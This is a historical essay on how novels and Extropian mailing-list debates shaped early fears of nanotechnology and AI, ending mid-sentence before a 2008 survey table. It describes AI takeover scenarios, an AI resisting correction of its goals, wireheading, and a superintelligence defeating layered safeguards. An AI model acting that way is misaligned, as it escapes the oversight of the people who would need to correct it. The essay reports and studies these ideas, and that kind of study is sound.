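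A novel is not evidence that the events it describes could happen, because the author decides whether the machines work. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a plot depends on five independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all five occur is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. People tend to judge the more detailed story more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in relations between America and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about the break alone. Yudkowsky later warned his readers against "generalization from fictional evidence".

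### Bova's Moonbase novels

Ben Bova, an American novelist and magazine editor, put nanomachines at the centre of two novels about a base on the Moon. In *Moonrise* (1996), the head of an aerospace company kills himself, and his widow, Joanna, marries one of its executives, Paul Stavenger. Joanna's unstable son Greg, still loyal to his dead father, arranges for the company's experimental nanomachines to kill Paul on the Moon (Kirkus Reviews, 1996). The sabotaged machines start to eat through Paul's spacesuit, and he opens his own face plate before they can finish (Maners, 1998).

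This disaster is much smaller than a grey goo scenario. The machines are a company's product, and they kill because a man with access to them has turned them into a weapon. Drexler had warned that careful engineering would not stop people who want to do harm. Bova depicted such harm through one victim, who has time to realise what is happening to his suit.

Joanna protects Greg, who goes back to work for the company. About eighteen years later he tries to close the base, even if he has to suffocate everybody in it. In the meantime, nanomachines save Doug, Joanna's son by Paul, from an otherwise fatal dose of radiation on the lunar surface.

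*Moonwar* (1998) is set about seven years later. A treaty has outlawed nanotechnology on Earth, and UN Secretary-General Georges Faure sends Peacekeeper troops to enforce it on Moonbase, which Doug now leads. Kirkus Reviews (1998) describes Doug's body as full of nanomachines that keep him healthy, so he has a personal interest in the outcome.

In a chapter that The Portalist reprinted in *Moonwar is a Thrilling Space Romp in Ben Bova's Grand Tour Series*, the leaders of the base discuss what to do. They cannot give up nanomachines, because the base would fail without them, and Joanna points out that they have been breaking the treaty since it was written. Doug suggests declaring independence, since a new country that has not signed the treaty need not obey it. They have food for perhaps a year but medicines for only three months, and Joanna wonders whether nanomachines could replace the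 medicines. It is an open secret that nanomachines keep her looking young. Her husband admits that he and the base's nanotechnologist have been trying, so far unsuccessfully, to make drinkable beer with nanomachines.

Bova's fiction includes details, such as the beer, that a table of doubling times would leave out. The base's dependence on the machines is a more serious point, which Drexler's argument against a ban had not covered. Drexler thought that reckless groups would evade a ban, but Bova's settlers, who are not reckless, would have to defy one to survive.

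Bova takes their side. The Publishers Weekly review *Moonwar* (1998) describes Doug looking for a nonviolent way to hold off the troops until independence makes the technology legal again. The ban's supporters include a Secretary-General with greedy plans and a small group of zealots, and a saboteur and an assassin are also working against the base. Bova wins the argument too easily against such opponents. A fair-minded official might have asked how Moonbase would stop someone else from doing what Greg did. Grossberg (1998), in another review titled *Moonwar*, compared the book with Robert Heinlein's novel about a lunar revolt and called Bova's vision similarly libertarian. Extropians who distrusted central authority would have found Bova's villains familiar.

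At least one reader took the opposite lesson from the first book. Silver's review of *Moonrise* called it a retelling of the "technophobic themes" of *Frankenstein*, with nanotechnology as the monster. That reading is hard to reconcile with the plot as the Publishers Weekly review describes it, in which the technology promises medical breakthroughs and the company opposes "neo-Luddites" who want to turn back the clock. But the murder is probably the most memorable use of nanomachines in the book, and readers may remember it even if the author favours the technology.

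### Bova's career and opinions

Early in his career, Bova (1932–2020) was a technical editor on Project Vanguard, an early American satellite programme, and then a science writer at the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bova, Ben*. In 1971 he took over *Analog*, a hard science fiction magazine, where he widened the range of stories and won six Hugo awards for his editing. From 1978 to 1982 he edited *Omni*, which mixed fiction with popular science. He left *Omni* four years before *Engines of Creation* came out, so he cannot have introduced either magazine's readers to that book.

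In Locus' *Ben Bova* (2000), Bova said that hard science fiction shares the basic optimism of science. He said its writers do not avoid a place because it may be dangerous: "if there are dangers we'll deal with them". He also thought that society might be better off suppressing research on ageing, but that "no force on Earth" could do so once people realised they could live for ever. Drexler said something similar about assemblers, although Bova expected the cure for ageing to come from an enzyme, not nanotechnology.

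Bova was less sure about nanomachines than his heroes are. In an interview that ActuSF's *Ben Bova et les Nanotechnologies* quotes, he imagined them rebuilding a patient's heart or clearing the arteries, but asked whether people could reliably program virus-sized machines "without having them run amuck". He thought this was why some people were already trying to control the technology. He worried about unreliable software, whereas the machines in *Moonrise* kill because somebody sabotaged them.

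Bova's views on AI are much harder to establish. In Middletown Public Library's *Interview about Ben Bova* (2021), an interviewee speaking after his death recalled that he considered the human element necessary and expected human culture to take a long time to change, but prefaced this with "From what little I know".

Bova's influence is best documented in the movement for space settlement. He was President Emeritus of the National Space Society, and in its tribute after his death, its chairman, Karlton Johnson, said his writings had contributed significantly to its mission. Bova seems to have thought of the Moonbase books as largely about settlement. During a discussion at MIT, which the university published as *Ben Bova* (2000), someone asked how long space colonies would keep sending wealth to Earth before they did "their own thing". He told the questioner to read *Moonrise* and *Moonwar*,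 and explained that settlements break away once they are reasonably self-sufficient. The National Space Society had grown partly out of the L5 Society, in which Drexler was active in the 1970s, so the two men moved in overlapping circles, though that doesn't show that either influenced the other.

Bova's one formal tie to the people who worried about these technologies was as an adviser to the Lifeboat Foundation, whose concerns include the misuse of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. This is weak evidence of involvement, because the foundation had 1,500 advisers on 38 boards, including Kurzweil, by August 2011 (Lifeboat Foundation, 2011). Its biography of Bova, *Dr. Ben Bova*, describes at length his novels, his prizes and the predictions it credits him with, but mentions no work on the safety of AI or nanotechnology.

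### Other ways to lose control

According to Scientific American's *Shamans of Small*, nanotechnology eventually became one of science fiction's core plot devices, along with time machines and interstellar travel. Novelists also wrote about machine minds, and they imagined several ways people could lose control without any sabotage.

| Work | What gets out of hand | How it starts | What limits it |
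|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, *True Names* (1981) | A security program | Its makers drop the project but leave a copy running | Hackers fight it across the network |
| Greg Bear, *Blood Music* (1985) | Intelligent cells | Their inventor smuggles them out of a laboratory in his own blood | Nothing on Earth |
| Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | An ancient superintelligence | Researchers follow instructions in an archive they have found | Laws of nature that vary across the galaxy |
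| Neal Stephenson, *The Diamond Age* (1995) | Swarms of airborne nanomachines | People release them deliberately | Defensive swarms |
| Stross, *Accelerando* (2005) | AIs and uploaded minds that outcompete people | Ordinary business | Nothing, so people move away |

Lightspeed's *Greg Bear* notes that Bear gets credit as one of the first authors to write about nanotechnology, in *Blood Music*, although his machines are living cells. In the novel, an inventor's employer orders him to destroy the cells, but he injects himself with them because he cannot bear to lose his work. The cells improve his health at first, then spread and absorb most of the life in North America. The inventor means no harm, but a safety rule does not help because he breaks it.

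*The Diamond Age* comes closest to Drexler's proposals. Household machines build goods from molecules that arrive through a pipe called the Feed. They resemble the desktop factories that Phoenix and Drexler described nine years later, which stop when their supply stops. In Stephenson's novel, whoever owns the Feed has political power over everyone who depends on it. Some characters are working on a technology called the Seed, which needs no pipe but would also let anybody make weapons. The novel's defensive swarms of tiny machines are Drexler's active shields, and they mostly work. But the dead machines settle as a black dust, a harm Drexler had not discussed. Poor people breathe the dust because they live outside the best-defended districts, and the heroine's brother falls seriously ill from it.

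A superintelligence is harder to write about, because authors cannot easily invent the thoughts of a character far cleverer than themselves. In *True Names*, Vinge avoided the problem by making his program still too slow to imitate a person in real time, so it answers messages only after long delays. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he divided the galaxy into zones and made great intelligence physically impossible in some of them, so that human characters could still matter there. He invented the zones for the plot, and they are not evidence that real AI would be limited. In the opening pages, researchers build a network from the archive's instructions and believe it is safe. Their position is much like that of the masters in Vinge's 1993 essay, who listen to a prisoner's helpful advice.

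Plots also need an antagonist. Stross complained on the list that science fiction still tended to revolve around a hero who "Does Things" until the story reaches a resolution. The superintelligence in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which enslaves whole civilisations, makes a much better villain than the one Bostrom imagined in 1998, which turns the universe into park benches but isn't hostile to anyone. A reader who learned about AI only from novels might therefore expect the danger to come from hatred.

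*Accelerando* depends less on a villain. In *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, Glenn (2022) describes the opening, in which an inventor takes a call from what claims to be a KGB-built AI that wants to defect. The callers are really uploaded brain scans of spiny lobsters that want to get away from people, and he finds them work crewing a space project. Two generations later, uploaded minds and AIs have turned most of the solar system into computing hardware, without a war or any single decision bringing this about.

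Some of this came from the Extropians. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, Max More recalled Stross saying that he got all the ideas in *Accelerando* from years of reading the Extropians' mailing list. But Stross told AFP that the list was one inspiration, and that he had also been trying to capture the "future shock" of working as a programmer at a dotcom company. The dates fit both accounts. Stross was posting on the list by February 2000, and the first of the stories he combined into the novel came out in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in 2001.

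Stross was a sceptical member of the list. When More denied in January 2001 that the Extropian principles had ever called for unbounded optimism, Stross replied that he had last read them about three years earlier but remembered a "pronounced emphasis on techno-optimism". His novel brought the list's ideas to a wider public, but it came too late to influence the list's debates in the 1990s.

### Did the stories change anybody's mind?

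Fiction has sometimes changed policy in ways historians can trace. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen. The general reported back that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. No comparable record connects a novel to the start of work on AI safety.

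Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which now works on the dangers of AI. In *Interview with Nate Soares*, he told Raskin that Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* is "probably one of my favorite books" and that Vinge came to a meeting on AI alignment that Soares attended in 2015. But he also said that science fiction is not a big part of his personality. The novel he remembers affecting him as a child is *Ender's Game*, which impressed him because it took eleven-year-olds seriously. He also sees the danger of AI differently from Vinge's novel, because he thinks malice is no easier to build into a machine than benevolence and expects something strange that has neither.

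Bostrom, one of the most influential members of his circle, told Raskin in *Interview with Nick Bostrom* that he read no science fiction when he was young and has never been much drawn to it, though he said many of his friends and colleagues are great fans. An anthology of nineteenth-century philosophers, which he picked up in a local library at about fifteen, introduced him to the world of ideas. Yudkowsky, by contrast, grew up on science fiction.

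No AI safety researcher seems to have said that Bova's novels led them to the subject. His influence on the field is plausible but undocumented. He told *Locus* that his readers were mostly in technical fields and that his books sold well at universities and NASA sites. Paul Stavenger's death may have prompted some of those readers to think about the misuse of nanomachines for the first time. But the novels came out ten years after *Engines of Creation*, when the Extropians had already been discussing the subject for years. Bova also wrote little about AI, the danger that most concerned the later field.

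Such testimony is easier to find from people who build technology. Nautilus reports that Sergey Brin of Google has named Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, which is set in a grim future, as a formative book, and that Jeff Bezos cites Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs help to run a utopia. Stross, quoted by Willison, complained in 2023 that rich men had read such novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Boucher and McAvan (2026) describe this as the generally accepted diagnosis. A businessman's favourite novel is weak evidence of why he built anything. But if Stross is even partly right, a frightening story can make its readers want the technology more.

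## How did admirers of these technologies come to fear them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bill Joy and Nick Bostrom all admired these technologies before they warned against them. Yudkowsky's change of mind is the easiest to follow because he posted to the Extropians list while it was happening and described it again about ten years later.

### What Yudkowsky read

At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. Pournelle was answering the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome think tank, who had warned that resources were running out and that famines were only years away. In a memoir, *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls dividing the world into scientists and engineers, who had raised living standards, and their opponents, who had resisted smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines.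 He came to distrust anybody who said technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed they wanted easy applause or a ban.

At eleven, Yudkowsky read Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* and began to dream of uploading his mind, building his own planet and exploring the galaxy. He later borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. In it, Vinge wrote that minds greater than ours would take the world "beyond our understanding" (p. 47). In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that when he read this he first thought "Yes, he's right", and then knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

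In November 1996, a few months after reading Vinge, seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list. The announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. He thought this person had grasped its "materialist Utopia" but missed the much more powerful technologies for enhancing intelligence.

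### The debate of August 1997

In late August 1997, members of the list discussed what would happen once somebody had assemblers. Finney predicted a band of "war zones". Bostrom expected the first power with nanotechnology to dominate the world. Mark Grant, another member, made fun of Bostrom by inventing posts from 1937 and 1337 that made the same prediction about nuclear weapons and gunpowder.

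Yudkowsky replied on 28 August that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could subdue an enemy within days, and that everyone could have it because it reproduces. If only three or four powers had it, he expected a balance somewhat like the nuclear one. If more than a hundred had it, he wrote, "We'd be doomed. QED." The number of powers does matter. If each has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war in a given year, the chance of a peaceful year is 96 per cent with four powers but only 37 per cent with a hundred.

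Anders Sandberg argued that defence would be easier than attack. He imagined a city divided into compartments by diamond walls, with fine tubes inside the walls to detect intruders. A breached compartment would turn into an inert scar, and the city would release simple "antibodies" that stick to the enemy's machines and clump them together. He thought the defenders would outproduce the attackers, because an antibody only has to stick, while an attacking machine has to copy itself, break in and survive.

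Yudkowsky answered that grey goo was overrated and that the real danger was "black goo", which is designed as a weapon. Its designers could also use nuclear bombs, so no rigid wall would protect the city. His main argument, which he called "destruction by induction", was that attackers who can destroy one cell of the city can destroy the next, until the city is the size of an apple core. This works only if the attackers can replace their losses and the defenders can't, which Yudkowsky assumed by surrounding the city with a sea of goo that had unlimited material. Sandberg's best reply was to put defences everywhere, so that no sea could form. Yudkowsky agreed that they would have to be everywhere, including the Earth's molten core.

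Other members questioned whether such a war would come suddenly. Carl Feynman (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, expected engineers to progress through a series of materials, each stiff enough to build the next. Machines about as strong as nylon would build Kevlar-like ones, followed by quartz-like, sapphire-like and finally the diamond-like machines that people feared. Each step would take thousands of "genius-years", so the world would have years of practice with weaker weapons. Eric Watt Forste (1997), in another message headed *Goo prophylaxis*, reminded Yudkowsky that the technology did not exist yet, and expected crude early designs to be easy to counter.

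Just before midnight on the same day, Yudkowsky posted his first solution, *NANO* (Yudkowsky, 1997), a plan for leaving Earth. Drexler, for example, would develop nanotechnology in a hidden laboratory, disable all nuclear weapons, turn the cities into colonies and fling them into space, at least 100,000 miles apart. He would release the technology and give up power only after that. Yudkowsky expected "a lot of 'I *like* Earth' whining". He listed the plan's weaknesses, including the need for a dictator and the possibility that one colony could destroy a thousand others.

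Three days later Dan Clemmensen proposed AI as the answer. He argued that human designers need days or years to devise a defence, while replicators copy themselves in minutes or hours, so nobody could respond in time once an attack began. A superintelligence might design defences as fast as the goo could spread. He therefore wanted to bring about the singularity before anyone could design "evil goo". Bostrom called this "an interesting proposal".

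The memoir matches these messages on the main points. Yudkowsky remembers that people promised unassailable diamond walls, and that he replied that diamond cannot withstand a nuclear weapon. He says that by the end of this debate, which he dates to 1997 or 1998, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was at stake. But he was less certain at the time than the memoir suggests. In 1997 he thought a city with layered defences might well survive a nuclear attack, and he told Sandberg that he was debating the claim that destruction is easier than creation, "not asserting it". The memoir also leaves out the space colonies and next describes his decision to build AI first. Clemmensen was already recommending this while Yudkowsky was planning the evacuation.

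Yudkowsky admits in the memoir that he was already planning to build AI and had only found a new reason to do so. The 1996 announcement confirms this, because in it he urged people to hurry when he did not yet fear nanotechnology.

### The argument for building AI first

In January 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI". He called active shields "a pipe dream" against military replicators. Billy Brown had asked a month earlier why anybody should build a self-improving AI. He now disputed Yudkowsky's pessimism about nuclear war and grey goo, but asked "Where do I sign up?" He wanted to make sure the AI would still have a decent chance of being sane if a truck hit Yudkowsky halfway through the project.

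The fullest statement of the argument is by Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*. It has six premises:

1. At the current rate, somebody will build molecular nanotechnology by about 2010.
2. Once many groups have it, attackers will have the advantage, and a war may well kill everybody.
3. Treaties and defences can delay such a war but not prevent it.
4. A superintelligence could prevent it.
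5. A determined effort could build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrives.
6. Building the superintelligence is less dangerous than letting nanotechnology come first.

Therefore, people who want intelligent life to survive should build a superintelligence as soon as they can.

Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He first put the midpoint at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier, but nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by October 2026. Feynman's five materials had offered a reason for doubt in 1997, and by January 1999 Clemmensen himself thought that nanotechnology without superintelligence was "essentially impossible". If that is true, nanotechnology could never have arrived before superintelligence.

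Nobody can test whether attackers would have the advantage, because neither side's machines exist. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway replicators had diverted attention from more serious issues, and repeated that manufacturers do not need replicators. Defenders might need them, however. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that a protective "immune system" will eventually have to replicate to keep up with new kinds of goo. A war could also be terrible without killing everyone. Yudkowsky's plan included survival stations in space, and if those worked, humanity could outlast a war on Earth.

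In March 2000 Yudkowsky called preventing a nanotechnological war "hopeless" in the long run, but he still wanted people to hold it off for a couple of years. Even a temporary delay would help AI arrive first, just as speeding up AI would. He opposed slowing nanotechnology itself because he thought only the careful groups would stop. Advocates of nanotechnology used similar reasoning to hurry their own work. After the attacks of September 2001, the Foresight Institute argued in *Nanotechnology*, an article published by The Kurzweil Library, for developing the technology quickly, while the work was still expensive and hard to hide. Yudkowsky and the institute each concluded that the safest course was to speed up the technology they already favoured, which is a reason to be suspicious of both conclusions.

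A superintelligence probably could stop such a war. In June 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that if one side built a better AI, "the war is won by the AI, period", because an intelligence has its own goals and would not stay loyal to its makers. But an AI powerful enough to disarm every army could also do as it liked with everybody else, so its ability to stop a war is reassuring only if the AI is safe.

Yudkowsky's timetable for AI was very optimistic. He thought AI would arrive in 2020 at the current rate of progress, and he hoped to bring this forward to between 2005 and 2010. He estimated that $100,000 would be enough to start the project and $300,000 would fund it for three years. By March 2000 he was also asking for nanocomputers that could do at least 10¹⁷ operations a second, and preferably 10²¹. Such computers would be an early product of molecular nanotechnology, which AI was supposed to arrive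 before.

The remaining premise compares the dangers. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys everything if it comes first. Let *c* be the chance that a carefully built superintelligence does so later, and *r* the chance that a rushed one does so now. Assume also that a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. Rushing then gives better odds of survival if

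1 − *r* > (1 − *n*)(1 − *c*)

The right-hand side is a product because people who survive nanotechnology still have to survive AI. If rushing adds no danger, so that *r* equals *c*, building AI first is always better. Bostrom made this point in his paper on the ethics of advanced AI, and concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care.

With *n* at 70 per cent and *c* at 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 27 per cent, so rushing is better even if a rushed AI has a 70 per cent chance of killing everybody. If *n* is 5 per cent instead, the right-hand side is 85.5 per cent, and rushing is worse once *r* exceeds 14.5 per cent. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a somewhat ironic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance of extinction from nanotechnology above 70 per cent. The figure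 is second-hand, but it fits the plan, in which he expected nanotechnology to end the world if nobody intervened. He gave little thought to how much danger haste would add, and wrote that people were in no position to be "picky, at all" about what kind of singularity they got.

### When AI became the danger

Yudkowsky already knew in 1998 that AI might kill everybody. He had once been sure that superintelligences, which he called "Powers", would be ethical and therefore spare him. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, from September of that year, he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity would hardly change whether the probability of such outcomes was 0 or 90 per cent.

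His goals therefore changed most in the following years. In 1998 he treated human extinction as something he might accept in exchange for a superintelligence, and later he treated it as the disaster to prevent. *Raised in Technophilia* does not mention the earlier attitude, so a reader of that essay alone would think he had simply overlooked the danger from AI.

In 2000, the year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky began working full time on how to give an AI a morality. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another part of the memoir, he says his reasons for starting mattered less than the fact that he was now thinking about the problem technically, after years of finding excuses not to. He still intended to build the AI. In January 2001 he agreed with John Marlow, a list member, that there might be nothing people could do if things went wrong. Marlow replied,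 "And you proceed!" Yudkowsky complained that "machinophobes" always assume that researchers never think about the implications of their work.

Later that year he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for an AI that would be "Friendly", meaning benevolent towards people. In his 1998 argument with Bostrom, he had wanted the AI to discover the right goals for itself, while Bostrom wanted designers to choose them. Yudkowsky now accepted that designers were responsible for the AI's goals, and he tried to supply the method Bostrom had lacked.

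He first warned readers not to expect an AI to have human psychology. People resent orders and seek power partly because evolution shaped them that way, so an AI would not necessarily rebel just because somebody gave it a goal, but it would not be kind by default either.

His main proposal was that an AI should treat its stated goals as evidence about what its programmers meant. Suppose they tell it to make people happy. An AI that took those words as its actual goal might drug everybody, and it would resist any programmer who tried to change its instructions. But if it treated the words as evidence, it would have a reason to welcome a correction, which is better evidence of what the programmers meant. The AI should also examine where its goals came from. If it found that one resulted from a typing mistake or a programmer's prejudice, it could treat that goal as an error to repair.

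The book also described ways such a system could fail. In a "subgoal stomp", a means replaces the end it was supposed to serve. For example, a machine told to cure a disease might come to value laboratories for their own sake. In "wireheading", a machine tampers with its own measure of success instead of doing the work.

This was a large advance on asking a superintelligence to discover morality, because it specified what the designers had to get right. Drexler praised the book for starting to close one of the biggest gaps in people's understanding of the future. But the design depends on an AI that already cares about what its programmers meant, and Yudkowsky did not show how to build one. He later decided that he had badly underestimated the problem. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, his essay about that mistake, took the lesson to be that a plan can still kill you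 even if you have a good argument for it.

He did not become hostile to technology in general. In 2008 he still thought that regulators caused deaths by delaying good medicines. He cited an estimate that the long American approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000.

### Joy's case for giving things up

Bill Joy was forty-three and a famous programmer when he became alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference.

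Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage argued that people would let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines would make better ones, until people depended on them too much to turn them off. Joy thought the reasoning had some merit before he saw that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bomb had seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy then read Moravec's *Robot*, which warned that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. He took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

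Joy had admired *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and knew about the dangers it described, but physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon, if ever. In 1999 a colleague told him that electronic components made from single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He concluded that the machines Kurzweil and Moravec described might be possible, and that he might be helping to build them.

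Joy worried most that robots, engineered viruses and nanomachines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Like Drexler, he thought that small groups could turn these technologies into weapons without the rare materials that nuclear weapons need. Because such groups would mostly need knowledge, he concluded that people should "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He suggested inspections and an oath for scientists. He cited America's decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

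The history of biological weapons also shows what is wrong with Joy's proposal. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then ran an enormous secret programme. By Joy's own argument, small groups could cheat even more easily. But he was asking working scientists to stop as a matter of conscience, and a voluntary refusal can slow a field even if not everyone joins.

In "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", Max More replied that a ban would be unworkable, and immoral because it would deny people cures. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, objected that Joy had imagined technology advancing rapidly while society did nothing. They pointed to public resistance to genetically modified food, which biotechnology companies had not expected.

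Some enthusiasts were surprised only that Joy had taken so long to notice the dangers. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000) wrote that others had noticed them much earlier, "possibly because we weren't busy building a successful computer company". Like Yudkowsky, he had come to futurism as a relief from the Club of Rome's predictions. He came to it through Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space colonies. He expected people to muddle through with "only a few major catastrophes".

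### Bostrom's catalogue of disasters

Bostrom joined the Extropians list in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce to make the movement more academically respectable. Tom Ough reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that by 2001 Bostrom was writing about how nanotechnology and machine intelligence could interfere with humanity's progress toward a transhuman future.

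Bostrom published "Existential Risks" in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had founded. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life", not just humanity, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He divided such risks into four classes.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
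| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | A world government that stops technological progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | An uploaded mind that takes over |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value | Evolution that rewards efficiency over pleasure and play |

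He listed the bangs roughly in order of probability, though he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered disease fifth, and accidental grey goo sixth, with asteroids near the bottom.

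He put nanotechnology first for a reason Yudkowsky had already given in arguing against Sandberg. He thought a destructive nanomachine would be much easier to build than a worldwide defence, so the world would probably be vulnerable for a time. For superintelligence, he imagined a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Four years earlier he had found it hard to imagine why anybody would build a mind that wanted only park benches. The new example showed how a sensible request could produce something just as strange. A similar mistake could also end in a shriek, if a flawed superintelligence left people alive in a much poorer world than they could have had.

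Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, though this was a personal judgement and not a calculation from separate estimates. His firmest argument was that people usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, which is impossible if an accident kills everybody.

The definition comes directly from transhumanism. Under it, a permanent ban on advanced technology would be an existential disaster even if everybody lived comfortably, because humanity would never reach its potential. Someone who does not value a posthuman future has less reason to count a crunch as a catastrophe, but can still worry about bangs. Unlike Joy, Bostrom therefore did not want to give up whole technologies, and he also thought that no one could stop a technology with large commercial potential. He instead proposed "differential technological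 development", or delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, he wanted defences against nanomachines in place before many countries had nanotechnological weapons.

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds several kinds of liberalism in transhumanist ideas of the future. Some transhumanists emphasised individuals' freedom to remake themselves, some trusted markets to organise knowledge, and others wanted to add up everybody's interests rationally over the long term. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes efforts to reduce existential risk as aiming to preserve intelligence and civilisation. Her account fits the split among the Extropians. People who rely on spontaneous order expect many free people to notice and correct mistakes, so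 they will worry much less about a single irreversible mistake than people who add up the interests of all future generations.

### The Extropians who disagreed

More answered this worry with the proactionary principle, which he proposed in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. In its strict form, the precautionary principle requires inventors to show that an invention is safe before they use it. He thought this requirement ignored the harm done by going without the invention. He valued the freedom to innovate very highly, and he wanted regulators to rely on science instead of public alarm, to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and to act in proportion to the likelihood and size of a harm.

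Taken literally, the principle allows strong restrictions. If AI had a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody, severe measures would be proportionate. Max More opposed such measures because he thought the probability was much lower and trusted people to adapt. People can therefore use his principle to ask the right questions about AI and still disagree about the answers.

Hanson doubted the sudden leap on which Yudkowsky's fears depended, and the two debated it at length in 2008. Hanson imagined a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and claims that it will soon take over the world economy. He compared this company to Douglas Engelbart's group. In the 1960s, Engelbart invented much of modern personal computing, partly to help people invent better tools. His ideas spread everywhere, but his group did not take over anything. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small innovations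 that rivals can copy or buy, so no single machine would get far ahead. He did expect conflict with machines, but he saw it as a form of the ordinary conflict between generations, which gets worse when change is faster.

His view weakens the case for fearing one badly designed AI more than it weakens the case for fearing AI in general. A world of many competing machines could still leave people powerless, as in *Accelerando*. But people would have more time to notice mistakes, and one laboratory's error would be less likely to determine the outcome for everyone.

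On 9 January 2026 Max More, his wife Natasha Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account of the debate by a writer who calls himself "firmly and unapologetically" pro-AI. Yudkowsky said that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. He now considers Friendly AI a failed project, because developers train systems whose workings they cannot inspect. He proposed a treaty under which America and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules.

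Other participants preferred several imperfect safeguards. If five safeguards each stop 90 per cent of failures, and they fail independently, one failure in 100,000 gets through all of them. Engineers make aircraft safe in a similar way. But a superintelligence trying to escape might defeat all five with one trick, and Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety makes most sense in that case.

More argued that leaving AI unbuilt is also dangerous, because everybody is dying of ageing and AI might help to prevent it. About 60 million people die each year, perhaps 40 million of them from causes related to ageing. If AI would end those 40 million deaths as soon as it arrived, and nothing else would, a year's delay would mean 40 million more deaths, or about 0.5 per cent of the world's population. Even if only people now alive count, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction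 by more than half a percentage point. More's case is strong if an extra year of work would make AI hardly any safer, but weaker if AI would take decades to cure ageing or if future generations also count.

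## Why did concern about AI grow while concern about molecular nanotechnology shrank?

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of a sudden end to intelligent life from Earth, and badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely. By 2008 people who studied such disasters rated the two about equally. AI safety is now a research field, while very few people work on the danger from assemblers.

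### Nearly equal in 2008

On 17–20 July 2008 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. On the last morning Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and after a coffee break Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix spoke about molecular manufacturing. The organisers also handed round a questionnaire, which asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, which included these:

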